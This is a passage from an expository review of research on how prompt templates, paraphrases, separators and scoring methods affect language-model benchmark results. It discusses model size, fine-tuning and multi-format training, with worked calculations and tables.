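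The software also needs a rule for scoring outputs in which it finds no answer. On a true-or-false task about software vulnerabilities, Foundation-Sec, another 8-billion-parameter model, scored 77.8% when these outputs were left out and 1.5% when they counted as wrong. These figures imply that the software found an answer in only about 2% of the model's outputs.

The third method uses another language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's output, and decides whether the output matches. It can recognise "fifty years" as "50 years" and find a letter in the middle of a sentence. But the judge also needs a prompt, and its decisions may depend on the wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge's majority choice was the same under both sets for eight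 of ten questions, and the other's for seven of ten. The sample is very small, and choosing the better response is probably harder than checking an answer against a reference.

Berriche and colleagues also compared log-probability scoring with text matching on the same questions. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4-31B scored 86.6% with log-probabilities and 45.7% when it wrote its answers. Qwen3.6-35B instead scored higher with written answers, at 85.9% compared with 59.2%. Qwen3.6 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and log-probability scoring skips that step, which may explain the lower score. Neither method is consistently stricter, so no fixed correction can convert one score into the other.

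Both of these models have well over 10 billion parameters. The three 8-billion-parameter models in the audit differed by only about 1 to 5 points on the same benchmark, although Primus-Merged differed by 17 points on a separate set of 100 questions.

### The case that sensitivity is an artefact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these scoring problems explain much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The models, all trained to follow instructions, answered questions from six benchmarks, each under 12 prompt templates written with GPT-4o's help. They always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain differences between templates.

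Hua and colleagues scored the answers with rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The rule-based scoring used log-probabilities for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and word overlap with the reference answer for NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts. For MATH, software extracted the final expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no rule-based scoring.

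The clearest result comes from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. With log-probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The table shows the average rank correlations under both kinds of scoring. The last column comes from a separate check by human raters, who marked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

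| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rule-based scoring | Judge | Questions with the same human mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | none | 0.81 | 88% |

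The ARC-Challenge result is convincing evidence that log-probability scoring badly underestimated Gemma 2's accuracy under some templates. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, but the model averaged about 90% when scored by the judge, with almost no variation across templates. The standard deviation of 0.28 is close to the maximum of roughly 0.33 possible with a range of 0.65, so the log-probability scores must have clustered near the two ends. The scoring rule probably worked for only some templates. One template, for instance, tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. If the software looks up the probability of "A" as the next token, it is comparing continuations that the model has been told not to write.

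The MATH results also support the argument, because the benchmark's rule-based scoring could already recognise equivalent answers and the judge made almost no difference to the rankings. Two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also varied less when the judge scored their answers, with Llama 2's standard deviation falling from 0.14 to 0.02.

### Problems with the comparison

For multiple-choice questions, switching to the judge changed both the model's task and how its answers were marked. Log-probability scoring ranks the options supplied with the question, while the judge marks an answer the model wrote. The drop from 0.28 to 0.005 therefore reflects both changes. Only the NarrativeQA and MATH results compare two ways of marking written answers.

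The judge improved the consistency of rankings less on other benchmarks than on ARC-Challenge. With the judge, the average correlation between rankings of the four open models was 0.74 on OpenbookQA and 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues' main figures for the judge are higher, at 0.94 and 0.90, because they cover all seven models. Adding the three stronger, proprietary models makes the ranking look steadier as long as they stay ahead of the open ones. On ARC-Challenge, the proprietary models averaged 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%, so changing the template would rarely move an open model above a proprietary one.

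One of the reported figures is also impossible. Hua and colleagues state that Gemma 2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.005. For a given range $R$, the standard deviation of 12 values is smallest when the other ten lie exactly halfway between the extremes. Even then it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(R/2)^2}{12}} = \frac{0.17}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.035,$$

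seven times the reported value. (Dividing by 11 instead of 12 makes it slightly larger.) Conversely, a standard deviation of 0.005 allows a range of at most about 0.025. Their detailed results give Gemma 2 a standard deviation of 0.0046, so the range is the more likely error, perhaps a misprint for 0.017.

The judge can add variation as well as remove it. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got nearly the same results for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

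### Stable averages and changing answers

Averaged over the six benchmarks, all 12 templates received the same mark from human raters on only 73% of questions. On the rest, the model's answer switched between right and wrong at least once, and on GPQA Diamond this happened for nearly half the questions. Hua and colleagues nonetheless take the human ratings as further evidence that templates barely matter. The raters agreed closely on the multiple-choice benchmarks but less so on NarrativeQA, where some of the apparent switches may be rating noise.

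The human ratings cover only Gemma 2 on multiple choice and GPT-4.1 mini on the other benchmarks. Agreement across templates can also mean that a model is consistently wrong. SimpleQA had the highest agreement, at 88%, but in Faghih and colleagues' sample of its questions, GPT-4.1 mini answered only 15.7% correctly in the original wording.

The tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is compatible with many changing answers. In the human check, Gemma 2's correctness changed on seven of the 50 questions, or 14%. ARC-Challenge's standard test set has 1,172 questions, and 14% of that is 164. If Gemma 2 had effectively tossed a coin on each of those 164 questions under every template, and never changed on the rest, its accuracy would have had a standard deviation of

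$$\frac{\sqrt{164 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1172} \approx 0.005.$$

Hua and colleagues report this value as a sign of robustness. It shows that no template was much better or worse than the others overall, so one template is enough for a good estimate of Gemma 2's average on this benchmark. A user who rewords a question may still get a different answer.

Faghih and colleagues looked for this kind of change directly in smaller models. They tested 13 models, including Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics. The models wrote free-form answers, and the marking accepted equivalent ones, so the problems of log-probability scoring don't apply. Average accuracy usually differed by at most 5 points between the original questions and their paraphrases. But depending on the model and benchmark, the mark for the original wording differed from the most common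 mark across all wordings on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting marks or answers.

Rewording questions can change a model's results on many of them while barely changing its overall accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 (a proprietary model of undisclosed size) answered 31% of the questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Its accuracy changed by only half a percentage point when each question was scored by its most common result across wordings instead of its result for the original wording.

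These results don't directly contradict those of Hua and colleagues, because Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format around a fixed question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself. Rewording the question seems to matter more. On ARC-Challenge, the judge-scored accuracy of Hua and colleagues' open models had standard deviations of only about 0.5 to 1 point across templates. On the same benchmark, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by 6 to 7 points.

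A paraphrase can also change what a question asks. Faghih and colleagues removed paraphrases that failed two automatic checks, and human annotators then accepted 92% to 98% of a sample as equivalent. This leaves a few faulty ones, and the more paraphrases a question has, the more likely it is that at least one is faulty. That may explain part of the drop on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters lost 4 to 6 points on average. Much larger models lost about as much, and a missing condition in a maths problem would hurt models of any size. The models may also have seen the original problems in training. On TruthfulQA, the same small models' scores changed by between −2 and +3 points, which faulty paraphrases alone wouldn't explain as easily.

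Judge scores also vary across versions of a prompt in larger models. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, gave Qwen-plus, a large model from Alibaba, 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and a judge graded the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less for instructions with a higher average score. However, some versions added ambiguity or unrelated text, which can make a request harder, and scores near 100 have little room to vary.

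A prompt's wording sometimes stops a small model from giving any answer. The CyberMetric benchmark asks for a reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Berriche and colleagues found that Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%. It scored 85.2% when the placeholder was removed and the rest of the evaluation was standardised. A judge could not have corrected the first score, because there was no answer to mark on those 490 questions.

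## Whether larger models are less sensitive to wording

Larger models tend to be less sensitive to wording than smaller ones from the same family, but the trend is irregular. The broadest comparison covers 50 open models and examines how the words of a question contribute to the answer. Studies that compare accuracy across prompts give mixed results, partly because a small model that is close to guessing can't get much less accurate when the wording changes. Differences in family and training can also affect sensitivity more than a twentyfold difference in size.

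### Splitting an answer into word effects

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, hide words of a question and record how the model's output changes. Their output score is the log-odds of the correct answer,

$$v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. The score is 0 at a probability of 50% and about −1.1 at 25%, the level of guessing among four options. To hide a word, the software replaces it with a filler token. The effect of a set of words $S$ is then

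$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible. The formula removes everything that smaller groups of words contribute and leaves what the words in $S$ add only when they appear together.

Suppose a question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the software can hide only "not" and "eggs". These invented scores come from two templates that differ in the capitals of the answer cue:

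| Visible words | Score with "Answer:" | Score with "ANSWER:" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| "not" | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| "eggs" | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With "Answer:", the effect of "not" is $-0.6 - (-1.1) = 0.5$ and that of "eggs" is $-2.1 - (-1.1) = -1.0$, because "eggs" alone points to the animals that do lay them. The two words together have an effect of

$$1.4 - (-0.6) - (-2.1) + (-1.1) = 3.0.$$

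Adding the three effects to the starting score of −1.1 gives 1.4, which is a probability of 80%. With "ANSWER:", the effects are −0.5, −0.6 and 3.6. The final score is again 1.4, so the model gives the same answer with the same confidence.

To compare templates, Qin and colleagues rescale the effects under each one so that the largest has a size of 1. (Strictly, the smallest also becomes 0, which makes little difference among thousands of effects.) They keep every effect whose size exceeds 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the rescaled effects of $S$ under the two templates and $\Omega$ is the set of effects kept, the interaction-based prompt sensitivity, or IPS, is

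$$\text{IPS} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{S \in \Omega} \frac{|a_S - b_S|}{(|a_S| + |b_S|)/2},$$

averaged over all pairs of templates and all questions. It runs from 0 for identical effects to 2. In the example, "not" contributes 2 because its sign reverses, "eggs" contributes 0.67 and the pair contributes 0, so the index is 0.89 even though the output is the same.

The full method also includes effects that need only one of several words, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a bad review. A question with $n$ words therefore has $2^{n+1}$ effects.

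### Fifty open models

Qin and colleagues computed the index for 50 models on ARC and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. Their five templates differed only in capitals, doubled colons and the punctuation after the option letters. On ARC, the index ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for the base version of Mistral 7B. Models with a higher index gave the same answer across templates less often, so the index tracks changes that a user would see.

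The table shows how the ARC index varies with size in six series of models.

| Series | 0.5B to 1B | 7B or 8B | 13B or 14B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 Instruct | 1.669 | 1.368 | – | – | 1.304 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1.684 | 1.565 | 1.454 | 1.430 | 1.268 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 1.668 | 1.499 | 1.425 | 1.406 | – |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 1.739 | 1.629 | 1.631 | 1.623 | – |
| Llama 2 Chat | – | 1.691 | 1.541 | – | 1.433 |
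| OLMo (base) | 1.632 | 1.699 | – | – | – |

The Qwen and Llama series support the paper's statement that sensitivity "systematically decreases" with size. OLMo 2 becomes less sensitive up to 7 billion parameters and then stays level up to 32 billion. The original OLMo, however, has a higher sensitivity index at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

A model's family matters at least as much as its size. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct has an index of 1.477, lower than those of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer and larger model from Qwen2's developer.

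Qin and colleagues link three other factors to lower sensitivity. One is instruction tuning, which lowered the index in nearly every pair of models they compared. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 1.655 to 1.473, a bigger drop than the one between Llama 2 Chat's 7B and 13B versions. But the tuned version of OLMoE had a slightly higher index than the base model.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Such models were generally more sensitive than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, had an index of 1.580, compared with 1.483 for the dense Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Whether this counts as a larger model doing worse depends on whether size is measured by total parameters or by parameters used per token.

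The remaining factor is few-shot prompting. Adding one solved example lowered the index considerably in most models, and adding more had a smaller effect. But the prompts with examples also began with an instruction to choose one option and give only its letter, which the original five templates lack. Some of the drop may come from that instruction.

All four factors mainly stabilized the effects that involve few words, which were already the most stable. Effects that depend on many words at once changed the most between templates, and neither size nor tuning helped much. If the correct answer depends on a combination of many words, a larger model may be more sensitive to wording than its overall index suggests.

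### What the index exaggerates and misses

Qin and colleagues call an effect unstable if its sign reverses, or if its size more than doubles or falls by more than half. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects in their case studies were unstable, as were most effects across all questions. When the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% of effects were stable, and about half of the effects reversed sign, as expected by chance.

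These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because the measure is relative and magnifies small effects. An effect that moves from 0.11 to −0.01 adds 2 to the sum, as much as one that moves from 1 to −1. Rescaling can also hide large changes. In the example above, the joint effect of "not" and "eggs" rose by 0.6, more than the 0.4 rise in the effect of "eggs", but it added nothing to the index because it was the largest effect under both templates.

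The absolute values are also hard to interpret because there is no measured baseline for unrelated effects. If the effects under two templates were unrelated, about half would differ in sign and contribute 2 each, and the rest would contribute something too. The index would be 1.5 if effect sizes followed an exponential distribution, and higher if most effects were close to zero, as they are in practice. It is therefore unclear how much stability an index of 1.6 represents.

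None of this necessarily undermines the ranking of models. Qin and colleagues repeated the calculation with 16 cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.20, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.99, so the difference between large and small models doesn't come only from effects near the cut-off.

More seriously, the size comparison doesn't hold accuracy fixed. If a model can't answer a question, hiding words may hardly change its output, leaving only small, irregular effects. Rescaling then sets the largest effect to 1 and raises many of the others above the cut-off. The index could therefore make weak models look unstable when they have no consistent way of answering the question.

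The filler token also differs within one series, Qwen3. Most of its models use the end-of-text token, but the 8B and 14B versions use an image-padding token. The trend reverses only between 4B (1.484) and 8B (1.499), which is also where the filler changes. That may be a coincidence, but a fair comparison would use the same filler throughout.

Most of the evidence comes from short multiple-choice questions because each extra word doubles the number of versions the model must process. Ten words need 1,024 versions, and twenty need over a million. To reduce this number for longer, open-ended requests, Qin and colleagues selected the informative words and merged some into phrases. They tested mainly Llama 2 models on these requests and found the same four factors, including when they paraphrased or reordered the instruction. The results extend beyond punctuation, but they come from a much narrower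 set of models.

### A statistical test with role instructions

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, also conclude that smaller models are less robust. They asked nine models a medical question with and without a prefix such as "Act as a doctor". The models' output was partly random, so two answers to the same prompt could differ. Rauba and colleagues therefore sampled several answers to each prompt and converted them into vectors that represent their meaning. They then compared how similar the answers to the original prompt were to each other with how similar they were to the answers to the prompt with the prefix.

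To judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, they pooled the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculated the difference each time. They counted the observed difference as significant if few random splits produced one as large.

The researchers expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came close to this pattern. Neither model's answers changed significantly for any medical role, while GPT-4's changed for two of the four other roles and GPT-3.5's for three. The seven smaller models' answers changed significantly in seven of 28 tests with medical roles, where a 5% false-positive rate would produce one or two significant results.

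Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to wording, however. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as GPT-3.5, with no shifts for medical roles and three for the others. Gemma 2 9B, which is larger than Llama 3.1 8B, shifted for three medical roles and none of the others. The much smaller SmolLM-135M shifted for only one medical role. The test didn't include different sizes of the same model, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

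A lack of significant shifts doesn't prove stability either. Phi-3-mini showed no significant shift for any of the eight roles, which could mean that the prefix didn't affect its answers or that they already varied too much for the test to detect a change. Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as mainly conceptual, and this part uses only one medical scenario.

### Thirty separators and two sizes of Llama

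In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that larger models are just as brittle. They changed only the character between the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, trying 30 separators that included a line break, an exclamation mark, a hash and a question mark. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned.

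The claim about scale is based on one comparison, between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Su and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with a line that named the separator. They present this as a way to raise accuracy, but their detailed scores also show how it affected the accuracy gap between the best and worst separators. The table gives average accuracy in percent and that gap in percentage points.

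| Benchmark | 8B: average | 8B: gap | 70B: average | 70B: gap | 8B: gap, separator named | 70B: gap, separator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.8 | 18.3 | 73.7 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.2 | 5.8 | 68.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29.9 | 29.1 | 52.2 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 |

Even without the extra line, the larger model had the smaller gap on two of the three benchmarks. The evidence that the 70B model is more brittle comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options. Guessing gives 20%, and the 8B model scored between 22% and 37% with 28 of the 30 separators. It scored above 50% only with the line break and the exclamation mark. With most separators, its score therefore had much less room to drop than the 70B model's.

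Adding a line that named the separator raised the 8B model's average from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its gap grew to 46 points while the 70B model's shrank to 18. The 70B model then varied less on all three benchmarks, including the one where the 8B model had varied less before, though the difference on MMLU is only about one point.

Training or prompt set-up can matter more than size here as well. Su and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Instruct further on general instructions and tested it with the same separators. Its gap on MMLU was about 1 point, so a model of that size can evidently tolerate changes of separator far better than the 70B model did. Su and colleagues don't report the gap before the training, so it isn't clear whether the small gap came from the training, the original model or the way they built the prompts.

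The widest gap they found on MMLU was 46 points, in GPT-4o. For this proprietary model, they had to extract the answer letter from a written response, which can fail because of formatting. Without two of the separators, the question mark and the colon, the gap would be 18 points.

### Two model families on visual questions

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models that answer questions about images. They created 48 formats by combining four sets of option labels, such as capital letters or Roman numerals, with four kinds of punctuation after the label and three separators between options. They also rotated the order of the options, so a preference for the first option can't explain the results. To compare model sizes, they used V*Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution images.

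| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 points |

The larger Gemma model's accuracy varied more across wordings than the smaller one's, but the larger Qwen model's varied much less. (The paper's text gives a range of 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which doesn't match the minimum and maximum it lists.) The Qwen comparison is probably more informative, because both Qwen models were accurate enough to lose many points, whereas Gemma 3 4B averaged 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

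The larger model was usually the better choice. Gemma 3 27B outscored the smaller Gemma 3 model in all 48 formats, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B outscored the 7B version in 41. In the other seven, the format helped the 7B model enough to outweigh the 32B model's extra parameters.

Rosenthal and colleagues also found a cause of sensitivity that has little to do with size. Some tokenizers merge an option label with its punctuation, so "(A)" becomes "(A" and ")" and the letter is not its own token. Accuracy often fell in formats where this happened. Gemma 3's tokenizer kept the labels separate in every format, and Gemma 3 varied least of the seven models in their main comparison.

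### How accuracy affects the comparison

A simple calculation shows how far low accuracy can distort a comparison. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among $m$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

If a bad template makes it lose half of what it knows, its accuracy falls by

$$\frac{k}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Suppose a template halves the share of four-option questions a model can answer, and the model picks at random on the rest. If that share starts at 10%, accuracy drops from 32.5% to 28.75%, or by less than 4 points. If it starts at 60%, accuracy drops from 70% to 47.5%, or by 22.5 points. The stronger model looks six times as sensitive, even though the template halved the share for both.

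Measuring accuracy in points above guessing partly corrects for this. On CommonsenseQA without the extra line, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31 points above guessing with its best separator and 2 points above with its worst, losing 93% of its margin. The 70B model fell from 55 points above guessing to 15, losing 73%. By this measure, the larger model was less sensitive, even though it lost more points.

Accuracy near 100% distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. If a model answers almost every question correctly under any template, its accuracy can't vary much, so an easy benchmark can make large models look more robust than they would be on harder questions. Qin and colleagues' index isn't limited in this way. It can rise even when accuracy doesn't change, and irregular effects in a weak model can push it up. A small model that does no better than guessing may therefore look very stable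 when judged by accuracy but very unstable when judged by the index.

The effect of model size can also depend on how the prompts differ. For Llama 2 Chat, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered Qin and colleagues' index by 0.11 when the templates differed in capitalization, and by 0.28 when they differed in added colons. There is no reason to expect the same figures for separators between demonstrations, let alone for role instructions or typos.

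Scoring also complicates comparisons between models, since a scoring rule may fail under some templates for one model but not for another. Comparing a base model of one size with an instruction-tuned model of another size adds a further difficulty. For instance, Llama 3 8B Instruct has a lower index (1.473) than the base version of Llama 2 70B (1.507), but the two models differ in generation, tuning and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

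### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of size would compare several models from one family and generation, with the same tokenizer, pre-training data and later training. Two sizes can't show where improvement levels off, as it did in OLMo 2, which improved between 1 and 7 billion parameters but not beyond. Researchers could look for the same pattern among small models in a series such as Qwen3.5, which has four sizes below 10 billion parameters. Developers sometimes train the sizes of one series differently, so they would have to confirm that the training was comparable.

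All models would receive the same questions, templates and demonstrations. The researcher would score written answers and log-probabilities separately and report how many outputs contained no readable answer. If a larger model was less sensitive to wording under only one scoring method, its output format would probably explain the difference.

Accuracy is harder to hold fixed, since larger models usually know more. A researcher can keep only the questions that every model answers correctly under most of a first set of templates, then count how many of these each model gets wrong under a second set. Selection and testing need different templates because a model that guessed correctly during selection will often guess wrongly later, and small models guess more. The retained questions would be easier than average, so the researcher should also report results for all the questions.

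## Fine-tuning compared with prompting when the wording changes

Fine-tuning a small model can improve its answers under wordings it has never seen, but how much depends heavily on the wordings in the training data. Training on several templates usually works better than training on one, but even then a model can score twice as high under the best template as under the worst. There is less evidence that fine-tuning makes a model more robust to rewording than few-shot prompting does, because many direct comparisons change the inputs but not the template.

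### New inputs and new templates

A fine-tuned model can handle new inputs but fail on a new template, or the reverse. For example, a model fine-tuned on film reviews that are always followed by the cue "Sentiment:" might learn to recognise praise but answer only after that cue. It would then cope with restaurant reviews followed by the same cue, but fail on film reviews followed by a question instead.

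*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) was the first comparison of fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (also called in-context learning, where the model learns from examples in the prompt) to match both model size and number of examples. Earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes, so fine-tuning could have done worse simply because its models were smaller. Mosbach and colleagues used the same models for both methods, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and tested them on datasets designed so that models could not rely on superficial cues. The two methods generalised about equally well, and the results of both varied widely. These datasets change the inputs, so the results are only weak evidence about new templates.

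Prompting can work better than fine-tuning when a model has to draw conclusions from new facts. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented facts that could not have been in any model's pre-training data, then either fine-tuned a model on them or put them in its prompt. Prompting generalised more flexibly on several kinds of inference, though there were exceptions. For instance, a model fine-tuned on "zorbs are heavier than plims" may be unable to answer whether plims are lighter than zorbs, although it can often do so when the sentence is in its prompt. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose size Google hasn't disclosed, so the result may not hold for small models.

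### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse on inputs unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain one way this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They consider a pre-trained network with a new, randomly initialised classification head. Because the head is wrong at first, training changes both the head and the features, the values the network computes from the input and passes to the head. But training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Along other directions, the features stay the same while the head changes, so the two no longer match.

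A network with two inputs can show the effect. Let $x_1$ measure praise in words that occur in the training reviews, and let $x_2$ measure praise in words that don't. The correct score is the total amount of praise, $x_1 + x_2$. Pre-training has produced one useful feature, $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0. Every training review has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a correct score of 1.

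If training reduces the squared error in small steps, the three parameters change in proportion to

$$\Delta v \propto (1 - vb_1)\,b_1, \qquad \Delta b_1 \propto (1 - vb_1)\,v, \qquad \Delta b_2 \propto (1 - vb_1)\,v\,x_2 = 0.$$

The weight $b_2$ never changes, because $x_2$ is always 0 in training. The other two weights, $v$ and $b_1$, increase together, and $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$.

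| Training | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $v$ | Score for familiar praise | Score for unfamiliar praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head and features | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |

Both kinds of training fit the training reviews perfectly, but only the network with frozen features gives unfamiliar praise the correct score of 1. The error from training the whole network depends on the initial value of the head, $v$. If $v$ starts at 2, the network gives unfamiliar praise a score of 1.82.

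Kumar and colleagues experimented on image models. Training the whole network worked better than training only the head when the test images resembled the training set, but worse when they didn't. Training the head first and then the whole network reduced this disadvantage, because the head was already roughly right when the features began to change.

Among language models, the argument applies most directly to those fine-tuned as classifiers with a new, randomly initialized head, which is probably how Raja and Vats fine-tuned GPT-2. A model trained to write its answer as text keeps its pre-trained output layer. It can still lose abilities during fine-tuning, but not because of a random head.

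### After training on one template

The GPT-2 classifiers kept their accuracy under two unfamiliar templates, but they never had to write an answer. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models, eight of them between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, to write random numbers. Every training prompt used the same sentence to ask for one number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread, and told the model to output nothing else.

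Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers per prompt and measured how far they were from the requested distribution. Fine-tuning reduced this error by a median factor of two to four for types of distribution and parameter values that were not in the training data. They also tested new templates by rewording the request in four ways, and report that the fine-tuned models did better under their worst rewording than the original models did under their best.

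The gains therefore survived rewording at least in part, but the comparison doesn't show how much. Suppose the original model's error ranged from 0.30 to 0.40 across wordings. A fine-tuned model with an error of 0.10 under the training template and 0.29 under a rewording would meet the same standard, even though rewording had erased almost all of its improvement.

Baldelli and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a more elaborate prompt instructing the model to write a random string and then derive its answer from it. This prompt helped models that could follow the procedure reliably, but it was less effective than fine-tuning and required more computation for each answer.

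Training on such a narrow prompt also affected the models' responses to other requests. In one test, the models had to write medical multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of outputs that software could read as a complete question with four options and an answer. "Probabilities" means training on the correct probability of each next token, and "samples" means training on numbers drawn from the distribution, with about ten times as many steps.

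| Model | Before training | After training on probabilities | After training on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.7% | 61.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.9% | 76.7% | 99.8% |

Two of the three smallest models lost all or nearly all of their ability to produce the format, while the third improved greatly. The effect of narrow training on responses to an unrelated prompt is evidently hard to predict from model size alone.

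Arithmetic scores fell more consistently. The average across all 12 models on GSM8K's school maths problems dropped after both kinds of training. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage models from working through a problem. But not every run lowered accuracy. On 100 problems, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped from 69% to 48% after the short training on probabilities, but it was 69% after a run on the same data with ten times as many steps.

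### Training on several answer formats

A developer can also put the variation into the training data. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions into four formats. A question about the largest planet, for example, would appear as a multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended question. Each format had three paraphrases. The researchers split the questions into training and test sets before rewriting them, so no version of a test question appeared in training.

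Liu and colleagues trained the models to write the correct answer, with no extra term in the loss. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of its three paraphrases in that format correctly. They then measured the percentage of questions each model solved in at least one format and the percentage it solved in all four. The table gives both percentages for two small models, along with the size of the training set relative to one with three multiple-choice paraphrases per question.

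| Training data | Relative size | GLM4-9B: at least one | GLM4-9B: all four | Llama 3.1 8B: at least one | Llama 3.1 8B: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.7 | 12.1 | 67.1 | 6.7 |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 81.6 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 6.8 |
| Random 10% of questions in four formats | 1.3 | 90.7 | 16.2 | 85.9 | 11.6 |
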